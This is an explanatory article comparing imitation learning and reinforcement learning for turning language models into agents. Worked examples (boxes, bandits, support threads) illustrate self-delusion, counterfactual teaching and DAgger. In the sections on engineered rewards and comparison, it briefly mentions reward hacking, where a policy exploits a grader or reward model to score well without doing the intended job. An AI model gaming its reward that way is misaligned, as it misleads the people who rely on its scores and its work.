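# Causal imitation learning and reinforcement learning with engineered rewards as ways to shape agent behaviour

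## Two ways to turn a predictive model into an agent

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning can both turn a predictive model into an agent, a program that chooses actions and responds to their results. Imitation learning trains the model to copy recorded expert behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains it to increase a reward, a numerical score that people design. Plain copying ignores that the agent now produces part of its own data and that the expert may have known things the agent does not. Causal imitation learning is a version of imitation learning that uses cause and effect to address both problems.

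### From predicting actions to choosing them

Both methods usually begin with a sequence model, which assigns a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items before it. In a large language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that, given a question about the capital of France, continues with the same question about Germany, then Italy.

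Now take a programmer with a bug report. She opens a file and reads it, changes a line, runs the tests and sees which ones fail. Her commands and edits are actions, and what the computer returns are observations. The whole sequence of actions and observations is an interaction history. A recorded history of someone competent doing the task is a demonstration. A sequence model trained on many demonstrations can look at a half-finished one and give the probability of each thing the programmer might do next:

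P(next action | actions and observations so far)

A small change turns this predictor into a coding assistant. The software draws an action from the probabilities, carries it out, adds the result to the history and repeats, instead of comparing the probabilities with what the programmer did. The probabilities now serve as a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. The formula is the same, but the earlier actions now come from the model instead of the programmer.

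Pre-training does not prepare a model for this. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model in pre-training never sees the consequences of its outputs, so it has no incentive to model them or to recognise its own text. Later training seems to change that. They measured how widely models spread their probabilities over the next token while reading, and found the spread three to four times lower when a post-trained model read its own writing than when it read other text. The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap. In OLMo-3 32B, an open model with a published checkpoint for each training stage, the gap appeared after plain imitation of assistant replies, before any reinforcement learning. This is indirect evidence that a model processes its own text differently, and it does not show whether the model draws the right conclusions from having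 written that text.

### Learning from interaction histories

Imitation learning means learning a policy from an expert's behaviour without being given a reward. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train the model to predict the expert's recorded action. At each step the training loss is −log P(the expert's action | the history so far), which is small when the model gave that action a high probability. The optimiser lowers the sum of these losses over all the demonstrations.

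People who train language models call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert, it uses the same loss function as pre-training but different data, and trainers leave the user's words out of the loss so that the model learns to write replies rather than questions. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. Lambert considers a million prompts enough to prepare a model for later training and says the returns diminish quickly beyond that.

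The expert can be another model. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a coding system in which one agent writes a test for a reported bug and another repairs the code. To train the test writer, they first recorded a stronger model doing the job, then fine-tuned their own model on the recordings. They kept a recording if the submission was valid and its test failed cleanly on the faulty code. They did not check at this stage whether the test passed on a correct repair, so some recordings may have included tests for the wrong behaviour, and cloning would train the model to copy those mistakes too.

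### Learning from an engineered reward

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Lambert's introductory case is a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. It observes the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy flips the switch at random. Over many episodes the algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

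r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In the standard setup for language models one reward covers a whole response, and γ is usually 1.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a thermostat from random behaviour, but realistically not a coding assistant, because random tokens almost never repair a program and nearly every attempt would earn the same reward of zero. Pre-training therefore usually comes first, to supply a policy that sometimes succeeds, and RL then corrects it. An RL environment consists of the training task and the grader that computes its reward. Designers have three main ways to engineer the reward.

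They can write the numbers themselves. After the imitation stage, Tao and colleagues trained their test writer by reinforcement learning on the following scale:

| What the agent submitted | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| A test that does not fail on the faulty code or does not pass on the reference repair | 0 |
| A test that does both, but sorts other candidate repairs with accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
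| The same, with accuracy from 0.8 to just below 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with perfect accuracy | 1.0 |

Accuracy here is the average of the rate at which the test passes correct repairs and the rate at which it fails incorrect ones. A successful attempt lost half its reward if it took over eight turns more than the shortest one. People chose every figure in the scheme, and they judged that submitting nothing valid is worse than submitting a useless test.

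For many tasks nobody can write such a scale. A tactful explanation or a helpful answer is easier to recognise than to define. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, designers therefore ask people to compare pairs of responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The learned reward is at best a proxy, according to Lambert, so trainers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting version.

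The third option is an automatic checker. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives this method the same objective as learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the expected reward of responses that the model itself generates, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For a mathematics problem, the function returns 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, it can run tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that a program satisfied, so an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. On repository tasks, an attempt scored 0 if it broke anything that had worked before, even if it met all 12 requirements and failed only one of 100 tests of existing behaviour.

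Partial credit makes it less likely that all attempts at a task get the same score. The algorithm in that experiment compared eight attempts at the same task and reinforced the better ones, so a group with equal scores provided no training signal. If only full success counted and each attempt had a 10% chance of it, all eight would get the same score 43% of the time. At a 5% chance, the figure would be 66%, so more of the training would be wasted on harder tasks.

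*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, explains that a checker program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. The book recommends making tasks checkable where possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. Writing a checker may also take a lot of work. Experts wrote the 1,700 tasks that Mehta and colleagues used, and those tasks came from the researchers' own company, Surge AI. A set of tests is also only a proxy for good software, and an agent can sometimes score well without doing the intended job, which is known as reward hacking.

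Imitation and reward are two sources of training signal, and in practice developers often use both to train one assistant. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose recipe Lambert treats as a standard, was first fine-tuned on more than 100,000 filtered examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. It was then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, followed by more reinforcement learning. Mehta and colleagues used no demonstrations, but they started from Kimi K2.7 Code, which already solved 60.1% of the tasks in a demanding test of software repair.

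### Observing a value and setting it

A barometer illustrates the difficulty with copying an expert. Its reading falls before storms because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that pressure is low on 20% of days, that storms come on 70% of those days and on 10% of the others, and that the barometer always reads correctly. Storms then occur on 22% of days. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 70%, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand should still put it at 22%, since the push has no effect on the air.

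Pushing the needle is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, so that its value carries no evidence about the causes that would normally have produced it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(·), the do-operator. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Causation and Manipulability*, the barometer case gives

P(storm | low reading) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm).

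The second formula comes from deleting one factor from a product. Without the intervention, the joint probability of pressure, reading and storm is P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure). The intervention deletes the middle factor, because pressure no longer affects the reading, and leaves the other two unchanged. Knowing which factor to delete requires knowing what causes what, and the recorded correlations alone do not establish that.

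Air pressure is a confounder in this example, a common cause that makes two things look related when neither affects the other. In imitation learning, the confounders that matter influence both the expert's action and the outcome. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the fairly healthy. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients on the cheap one recover more often. If each patient's condition was recorded, this can be corrected by comparing equally ill patients. Without that record, the cheap treatment looks better. When the hidden variable makes the causal effect impossible to compute from the available quantities, collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

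*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes questions about seeing, doing and imagining. For a driver, a seeing question is what an observation indicates about the state of the world, a doing question is whether braking hard will prevent an accident, and an imagining question is the counterfactual one of whether braking hard did prevent an accident. Behaviour cloning fits a model to data of the first kind, but an agent needs answers to questions of the second kind.

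### The hope of doing without reward maximisation

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, October 2021), a paper from DeepMind, considers whether prediction might be enough to produce a general agent. It discusses a model trained on demonstrations of many different tasks, such as a driver steering a vehicle or a guided robot arm moving objects. Such a model adapts quickly when it only observes. At first the expert could be performing any of several tasks, but each action and observation narrows the possibilities, and the model's predictions converge. If the same held when the model chose the actions, anyone with enough recordings could build a general agent that inferred its task as it went along, without what Ortega and colleagues call "expensive reward maximization procedures", though they do not quantify the expense.

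Their answer was no, at least under conditions as general as those that suffice for prediction. The expert's actions reflected what the expert knew. The model's own actions do not, yet a model that conditions on them in the ordinary way treats them as if they did, an error called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues showed that the agent should instead enter its past actions as interventions and its observations as ordinary evidence:

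P(next action | do(past actions), past observations)

Computing this requires knowledge of the causal structure, which recordings alone do not generally supply. Recordings can still be enough in restricted cases, for example when the visible state contains everything relevant to the task and the expert follows a fixed policy. They are also roughly enough when the observations are rich enough to reveal the task, since the error should then be negligible, according to the paper. This exception covers many cases. A coding assistant with a detailed specification and access to the whole repository can see most of what an expert programmer saw. An assistant that has only one vague sentence, and that learned from programmers who had spoken to the customer, is in a much worse position.

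### Terms of comparison

Both routes depend on human decisions. In behaviour cloning, people must choose whose behaviour to copy, and causal imitation also requires assumptions about what may have influenced the expert. In reinforcement learning, people must specify a reward and tasks on which to compute it. The routes also need different information. Imitation needs recorded histories and may also use an expert who can answer questions during training, while reinforcement learning needs an environment where the agent can try things and have them graded.

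The two methods also fail in different ways. An imitator can draw false conclusions from its own actions or miss the hidden reason for the expert's, while a reward maximiser can score well without doing what its designers intended. Imitation requires experts' time and recordings, and reinforcement learning requires graders, human ratings and computing power. It is not obvious in advance which will be more expensive.

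The last point of comparison is whether the agent can outperform its teacher. Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour cloning matches the expert's performance even when the learner does not know the reward. They use inverse reinforcement learning to exceed that performance consistently. This method infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then optimises it, but it requires some prior knowledge of the reward's form. An engineered reward does not limit the agent to the expert's performance. The one Mehta and colleagues used counts the checks a program passes, whether or not any programmer would have written it that way.

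## Why copying predicted actions misleads an agent about its task

Self-delusion is the error of treating one's own action as if it reflected an expert's knowledge. Even a model that predicts the expert perfectly makes this error, so bad training is not the cause. The smallest example involves two boxes and one guess.

### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In the version Ortega and colleagues use, an expert learns θ, opens box θ and always gets the prize. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert had learned θ beforehand.

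A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time, so P(a) = 1/2, where a is the box opened. It also learns that the prize always follows, so P(prize | a) = 1 for either box. Both are correct predictions about the expert. Someone who watches the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is there:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

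The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that it does so when the prize is in box 2.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no access to θ, so it samples from P(a), which gives each box probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. If the software adds this choice to the history in the usual way, the model repeats the calculation above and assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in box 1. Had it picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. The actual chance that the chosen box holds the prize is 1/2 in both cases.

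The coin toss had no connection with θ, so the agent should keep its original belief about θ and average over the two possibilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

θ is the confounder here, as air pressure was for the barometer. Intervening cuts the link from θ to the choice and leaves the links to the result in place. The agent can therefore still learn from what it finds in the box. With o for the outcome, the two ways of updating are:

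| Treatment of the agent's own action | Belief about θ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(θ given a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ, a) |
| Intervening | P(θ given do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o given θ, a) |

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. The action is evidence about θ if the expert took it, but not if the agent took it without knowing θ.

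If the agent opens box 1, finds the frog and treats its action as an intervention, it correctly concludes that the prize is certain to be in box 2. Conditioning on the action instead gives zero for both boxes, because this expert would never have opened a box with a frog in it, and the formula divides by zero. With a less reliable expert, the formula no longer divides by zero, but conditioning still gives the wrong answer. If the expert picks the right box 90% of the time, an agent that chooses box 1 at random and conditions on that choice puts the chance of a prize there at 90%.

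Deleting the agent's actions from the history would not help. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, explain why with the example of a statistician who observes a value x₁, simulates the next value x₂ from her model, and feeds x₂ to the source of the data. The source then returns x₃, which depends on x₂. She should not update on x₂, because her own model generated it, but she needs it to interpret x₃, just as the agent needs to remember which box the frog was in.

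As with the barometer, the recordings alone do not justify the correction. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the recordings would look the same, but the agent would be right to expect a prize after any choice. If the agent can see θ before it acts, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action adds no information about θ.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem, although its practitioners rarely mention causality. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning models assign no probability to the agent's actions. An action only selects the distribution the next observation comes from, so there is no factor P(a | θ) to include by mistake. The error becomes possible when a single model predicts both actions and observations, as a sequence model does.

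### Five arms and a run of failures

Ortega and colleagues illustrate what happens over many actions with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms pay at different rates. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others pays 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator does not know which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best.

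Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, it weighs the possibilities like this:

Arm 3 is the best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030

Another particular arm is the best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

There are four other arms, so the belief in arm 3 rises to 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015), or 33%, even though the pull failed. If the agent intervenes, the middle factor drops out, and the weights are 0.05 for arm 3 and 0.15 for each of the others. The belief in arm 3 then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15), or about 8%.

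| After the agent's own pull of arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, conditioning | Belief in arm 3, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 33% | 8% |
| Reward | 82% | 43% |

33% would be the right answer for someone watching the expert, because the expert's choice of arm 3 is stronger evidence than one failed pull. The imitator draws the same inference from its own pull, even though it chose that arm at random.

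The error compounds because each failed pull doubles the odds of that arm against any other. The pull multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure divides them by only 0.75/0.25 = 3. After ten failures in a row on the same arm, a conditioning agent would be 99.6% sure that it had found the best one. The belief also affects the agent's next action. After the first failure, the conditioning agent's probability of pulling arm 3 again rises from 20% to 27%, while the intervening agent's falls to 14%.

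Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of twenty pulls for each method, in which arm 1 is the best. One conditioning agent pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times and tried arm 1 only once. The third happened to settle on arm 1. All three intervening agents tried several arms, and in the last ten rounds they pulled arm 1 nine, eight and eight times.

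Three runs per method are enough to illustrate the point but not to prove it, and these runs do not quite match the stated probabilities. An imitator that was certain about the best arm would still pull it only 60% of the time, because the expert does. The run with arm 3 ends in 18 identical pulls, which would happen at most about once in 10,000 attempts under those probabilities. The printed runs may come from a less noisy expert than the one in the formulas. The argument for intervening does not depend on these runs, because it follows from the arithmetic of the update.

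### Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it

When the agent treats its past actions as interventions, its next action comes from an average over the possible values of θ:

P(next action | do(past actions), observations) = Σ P(next action | θ, history) × P(θ | do(past actions), observations)

The sum runs over all values of θ. The first factor is the probability that the expert would take the action if θ were true, and the second is the agent's current belief in θ. Instead of computing the sum, the agent can draw one value of θ at random according to its beliefs, then draw an action from the expert's policy for that value. Each action has the same probability either way, because the sum adds up the chances of reaching that action through each θ.

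In the bandit, after a failed pull of arm 3, the belief is 1/13 for arm 3 and 3/13 for each other arm. The agent draws arm 3 as its hypothesis with probability 1/13 and then pulls it with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it pulls arm 3 with probability 0.1. The total probability of pulling arm 3 is therefore 1/13 × 0.6 + 12/13 × 0.1, or about 14%, as before.

This is essentially Thompson sampling, a well-known way for an agent to balance using what it knows against learning more. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) contrasts it with a greedy rule that always acts on the average estimate. A Thompson sampler draws a complete hypothesis from its current belief and takes the action with the highest expected reward under it. An uncertain agent therefore tries different actions, and it tries fewer of them as its belief narrows. The imitator differs only in that it copies the expert under the drawn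 hypothesis instead of maximising reward. If the expert is perfect, the two methods behave the same way. The careless bandit expert, however, averages a reward of 0.55 per pull, and so does an imitator that has identified the best arm, although always pulling that arm would average 0.75.

A conditioning agent can draw hypotheses in the same way, so drawing them doesn't by itself protect an agent from being misled. The belief it draws from must also change only in response to observations. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a language model to draw hypotheses as an explicit step. How well the agent explored depended heavily on the model's temperature, which controls how random its draws are.

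### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun proposed the formula for acting on past interventions in a 2008 paper, which appeared in a journal in 2010, and called it the Bayesian control rule. They considered a designer who does not know which environment an agent will face. The designer has an expert controller for each possible environment and wants to build one agent that works in all of them.

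They looked for the agent whose behaviour deviates as little as possible, on average, from that of the right expert. They measured the deviation by relative entropy, another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data with the wrong predictor. If the agent only watches, the best solution is ordinary Bayesian prediction. If it also acts, and the calculation treats its past actions as interventions, the unique solution is the Bayesian control rule. The belief in each environment is then proportional to

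prior probability × the probability of each observation, given that environment and the actions so far

No factor for the actions appears. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013), by the same two researchers, calls the method Thompson sampling and argues that it follows from Bayesian reasoning about which policy is best, so it is more than a useful heuristic.

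*Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) says that an agent following the rule does not, in general, end up behaving like the right expert, but proves that it does for a finite set of environments under two conditions. The first is boundedness. The agent accumulates evidence for the true environment over a rival at a rate that depends on its actions, and the total must, with high probability, stay within a fixed distance of its average. Otherwise, an unlucky stretch could leave the agent assigning almost no probability to the true environment.

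The second condition, consistency, applies when two environments look the same as long as the agent follows the expert for the true one. The experts for both must then recommend the same behaviour. Otherwise, the agent might alternate between their recommendations forever without learning which environment it is in.

Even when the Bayesian control rule converges, it can be very slow. Ortega and Braun describe a task in which the agent is rewarded only after k consecutive A's, and any B sends it back to the start. A second environment reverses the roles of A and B. An agent that plans ahead tries k A's in a row, then k B's if necessary, so it identifies its environment in a number of steps proportional to k. The Bayesian control rule starts with equal belief in both environments, and nothing changes that belief until a reward arrives. Until then, it draws one of the two hypotheses at random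 on every step and acts on it, so it needs about 2ᵏ steps to produce a long enough run by chance, or about a million for k = 20. Ortega and Braun suggest that keeping each drawn hypothesis for several steps would help, though not in every changing environment.

In their simulations with a ten-armed bandit, averaged over 1,000 runs, the rule did considerably worse at the start than Gittins indices, a method that computes in advance how valuable each arm is to explore, but eventually did as well. A strategy that mostly pulled the best-looking arm and occasionally a random one got stuck, choosing the best arm only about 60% of the time. These results show that an agent can act well while ignoring its own actions as evidence. But the researchers supplied the list of possible environments and the right policy for each, which a collection of recordings does not contain.

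### When the model's own words are the actions

For a language model, actions and observations are both tokens. Ortega and colleagues consider a conversation in which a user writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the user writes x₃ and the model has to produce x₄. Here θ stands for whatever the writers of the training text knew that the model cannot see, such as their intentions or the facts in front of them. If people wrote all the words so far, the belief about θ should be

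P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

When the model wrote x₂, the factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) has to go:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Suppose a model learned from technical support threads in which the engineers had read the server log before replying and named the right fault 90% of the time. A user now reports that a checkout page is down. The cause is equally likely to be the database or the network, and the model, which has no log, happens to write that it is the database. The user replies "OK, what should I change?", which is equally likely in both cases. If the model conditions on its own diagnosis, it now assigns a 90% probability to a database fault and gives confident instructions for repairing it, although the correct probability is still 50%.

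Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text, where it looks like the work of someone who had checked, and the model then elaborates on it. They argue that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not solve this, because the model has learned the recorded data correctly.

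It is also not obvious where to make the correction, because a language model outputs P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) directly, without first calculating a belief about θ. It learned that probability from text in which other people wrote x₂. Ortega and colleagues recommend thinking of a token the model wrote and the same token from someone else as entirely different symbols.

Chat formats mark which turns belong to the assistant, but the label alone does not solve the problem. In plain supervised fine-tuning, people or other models that may have known θ wrote the assistant's turns in the training data, so a model that fits the data well should treat text in those turns as evidence about θ. As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, which changes the training by asking the expert what to do after the learner's own action.

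Self-delusion is easy to confuse with exposure bias, the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own text, which lets small errors build up. Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* separates the two and argues that fine-tuning on human feedback reduces exposure bias without explicitly addressing the confounding. Douglas and colleagues are more optimistic about further training. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results eliminates the delusion in the limit, because the actions in the new data no longer reflect anything hidden from the model. The two positions are compatible if the success of further training depends on whether the feedback reflects what really happened after the model acted. For example, a rater who cannot tell that "database" was a guess will not correct it.

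### When the observations correct the error

The factor P(a | θ) does no harm if it is the same for every value of θ that is still possible. This happens when the expert's choice did not depend on anything hidden from the agent, or when the observations have already narrowed θ to one value. The second case is why rich observations make the error negligible.

Between these cases, the size of the error depends on how much the observations reveal compared with what the expert's actions would have revealed. Suppose the user in the support example pastes in a log that is 99 times as likely with a network fault as with a database fault. Conditioning then gives a database fault a probability of 8%, when the correct figure is 1%. The model's estimate is still wrong, but it will now recommend the right repair. The same happens in the bandit example if the best arm pays out 95% of the time and the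 others 5%. After a first failed pull, the agent's belief that the pulled arm is best falls to about 7% under conditioning, compared with 1% under intervening, so the agent tries another arm.

The difficult cases arise when the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones. For example, Ortega and colleagues describe an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer the menu has cheeseburgers, however often the customer says it has tacos instead.

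### Tests in language models

Few experiments have tested this in language models. A direct test would give a model recordings of an informed expert, let the model make an uninformed choice, and check whether its stated chance of success went up. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do exactly that, but several measure something close to it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded the probability each model gave to its answer. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In one condition the second prompt contained no new information, so the model's confidence should not have changed. In that condition, the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, an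 open model from Google, was on average 0.001 higher than it should have been when the answer was hidden and 0.210 higher when it was shown. Across all conditions, including those with advice from a fictitious second model, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown.

Self-delusion predicts this result, since the model's own answer acted as evidence for itself. Simple copying does not explain it well. When the task was to pick the even number out of two and the model was shown the wrong number as its own answer, it switched away 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. But confidence was measured as the probability of the words in the final answer. People who have written down an answer tend to repeat it, and a model that had learned this habit would give the same result without any change in its estimate of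 the latitude. The same model also gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight that Bayes' rule would, so it did not simply stick to its answers.

Experiments with repeated actions show a similar pattern. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave models bandit histories of random choices, with the last action repeated up to 100 times. Gemma2 2B became more certain of an action the more often it appeared, even when its reward was low, which resembles the ten failed pulls above. The 27B version did not do this, but made a different mistake by favouring the best of the few arms it had already tried. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two arms gave rewards equally often. Models almost always tried the first arm first and tended to stay with it after an early win. This is weaker evidence, because some persistence after a win is reasonable.

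*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an agent trained by imitation on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agent repeated one failed action until the episode ended. A conditioning agent would behave this way, but so would an agent that had never seen an expert recover from a mistake, and the paper does not test which explanation is right.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model's past mistakes in its context make further ones more likely, and that hiding older turns helps on tasks that do not need them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) builds on that work and finds that the effect does not depend on model size and disappears when the model reasons before answering. The effect may be related to self-delusion, with the writer's competence as the hidden variable. A model that reads a history full of mistakes may predict that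 the same writer will make more.

*MM-Snowball* (2026) challenges the idea that rich observations make the error negligible. It tests models that answer a series of questions about an image. Early mistakes grew as the conversation went on, even though the image was always available. The analysis suggests that the models suppressed the visual evidence rather than losing it, so an observation that settles the question helps only if the model gives it enough weight.

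A model can discount its own words only if it can tell which ones they are. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written the message before the question, and only seven met its criterion for recognising their own messages. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured lower uncertainty when models read their own text. This effect was almost absent at around 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion. They did not test agents whose own output alternates with files and tool results, where a mistake about who wrote a passage could affect many later actions.

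## Learning from an expert who can be asked during training

Unlike recordings, an expert who is present during training can supply the right action to take after a choice the learner made itself. Ortega and colleagues call this method counterfactual teaching, because the learner trains on actions that the expert would have taken but did not.

### Counterfactual teaching

At the start of each training episode, the software draws a task θ and reveals it to the expert but not to the learner. Each step then goes as follows:

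1. The learner gives a probability for each action the expert might take next.
2. It samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert, who knows θ and has seen the history so far, reveals what it would have done.
4. The optimiser lowers −log P(the expert's action), using the probabilities from step 1.
5. The software discards the expert's action, and the environment responds to the learner's. The learner also trains to predict that response.

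The learner is penalised only for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for sampling a bad action. No gradient passes through the sampled action, so the optimiser treats it as fixed. If a gradient did pass through it, the optimiser could reduce later losses by steering the learner towards situations where the expert is easy to predict.

The five-armed bandit shows why this produces the right policy. Take 1,000 episodes in which the learner, knowing nothing, pulls arm 3 first, and 1,000 recordings in which the expert did so:

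| | Learner pulled arm 3 | Expert pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is the best | 200 | 600 |
| The pull earns nothing | 650 | 450 |
| Of those, the expert's next choice is arm 3 | 90 | 120 |
| Share | 14% | 27% |

The log loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency. A learner trained on the recordings therefore learns to predict 27%, the deluded figure. With counterfactual teaching, it learns to predict 14%, the result of treating the first pull as an intervention.

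The general proof follows the same reasoning. The learner cannot see θ, so the probability of its past actions is the same for every θ and cancels out. Among episodes that reach a given history, θ therefore follows the distribution P(θ | do(past actions), observations). Averaging the expert's answers over that distribution gives the interventional policy. The proof assumes that the model can represent this policy and that training finds it.

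None of this works with a fixed set of recordings. If the expert in a recording pulled arm 1 and the learner pulls arm 3, the recording does not show what happens next. The software could switch to a recording that starts with arm 3, but arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings and in only 20% of the learner's episodes. A dataset containing every possible sequence would have the same problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to build the necessary assumptions about the confounder into training.

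### DAgger and compounding error

Roboticists had already developed almost the same procedure for a different reason. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. Then, in each of several rounds, the learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far.

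DAgger is meant to prevent compounding error. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One error can take it somewhere the recordings never covered, where it may go on failing until the end. There are T chances to make that first error and up to T steps to pay for it, so the total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

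T²ε

If the policy instead has error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, the bound is

uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, the first bound is 100. With u = 5, the second is 0.5. The advantage disappears when mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T. It may also be harder to keep ε low in the learner's own states, which are more varied.

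Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by training a simple linear controller to imitate a human player in a racing game whose track floats in space. More laps of expert driving did not help the cloned controller, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, while the player trained with DAgger learned to get free.

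The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it also had information the learner lacked. Ross and colleagues did not analyse this difference in information, but according to Ortega and colleagues, it determines whether asking the expert is merely helpful or necessary. Better prediction of the expert shrinks DAgger's advantage over cloning but does not reduce the bias from a hidden θ.

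### When cloning is good enough

The T² bound is less of a threat to modern models than it once appeared. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the log loss that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they proved that the learner's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

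8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and n is the number of recordings. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof is based on whole episodes. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The share of recorded episodes with a disagreement therefore shows how often the learner will go wrong on its own, and it loses at most R in reward in each such episode.

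The result requires the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because with a separate policy for each step log|Π| itself grows with T. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method of asking the expert does better in general, whether or not the expert acts partly at random. They constructed cases where asking helps a great deal, such as an expert whose first move is very hard to copy but easy to correct afterwards, but they concede that these cases are somewhat contrived.

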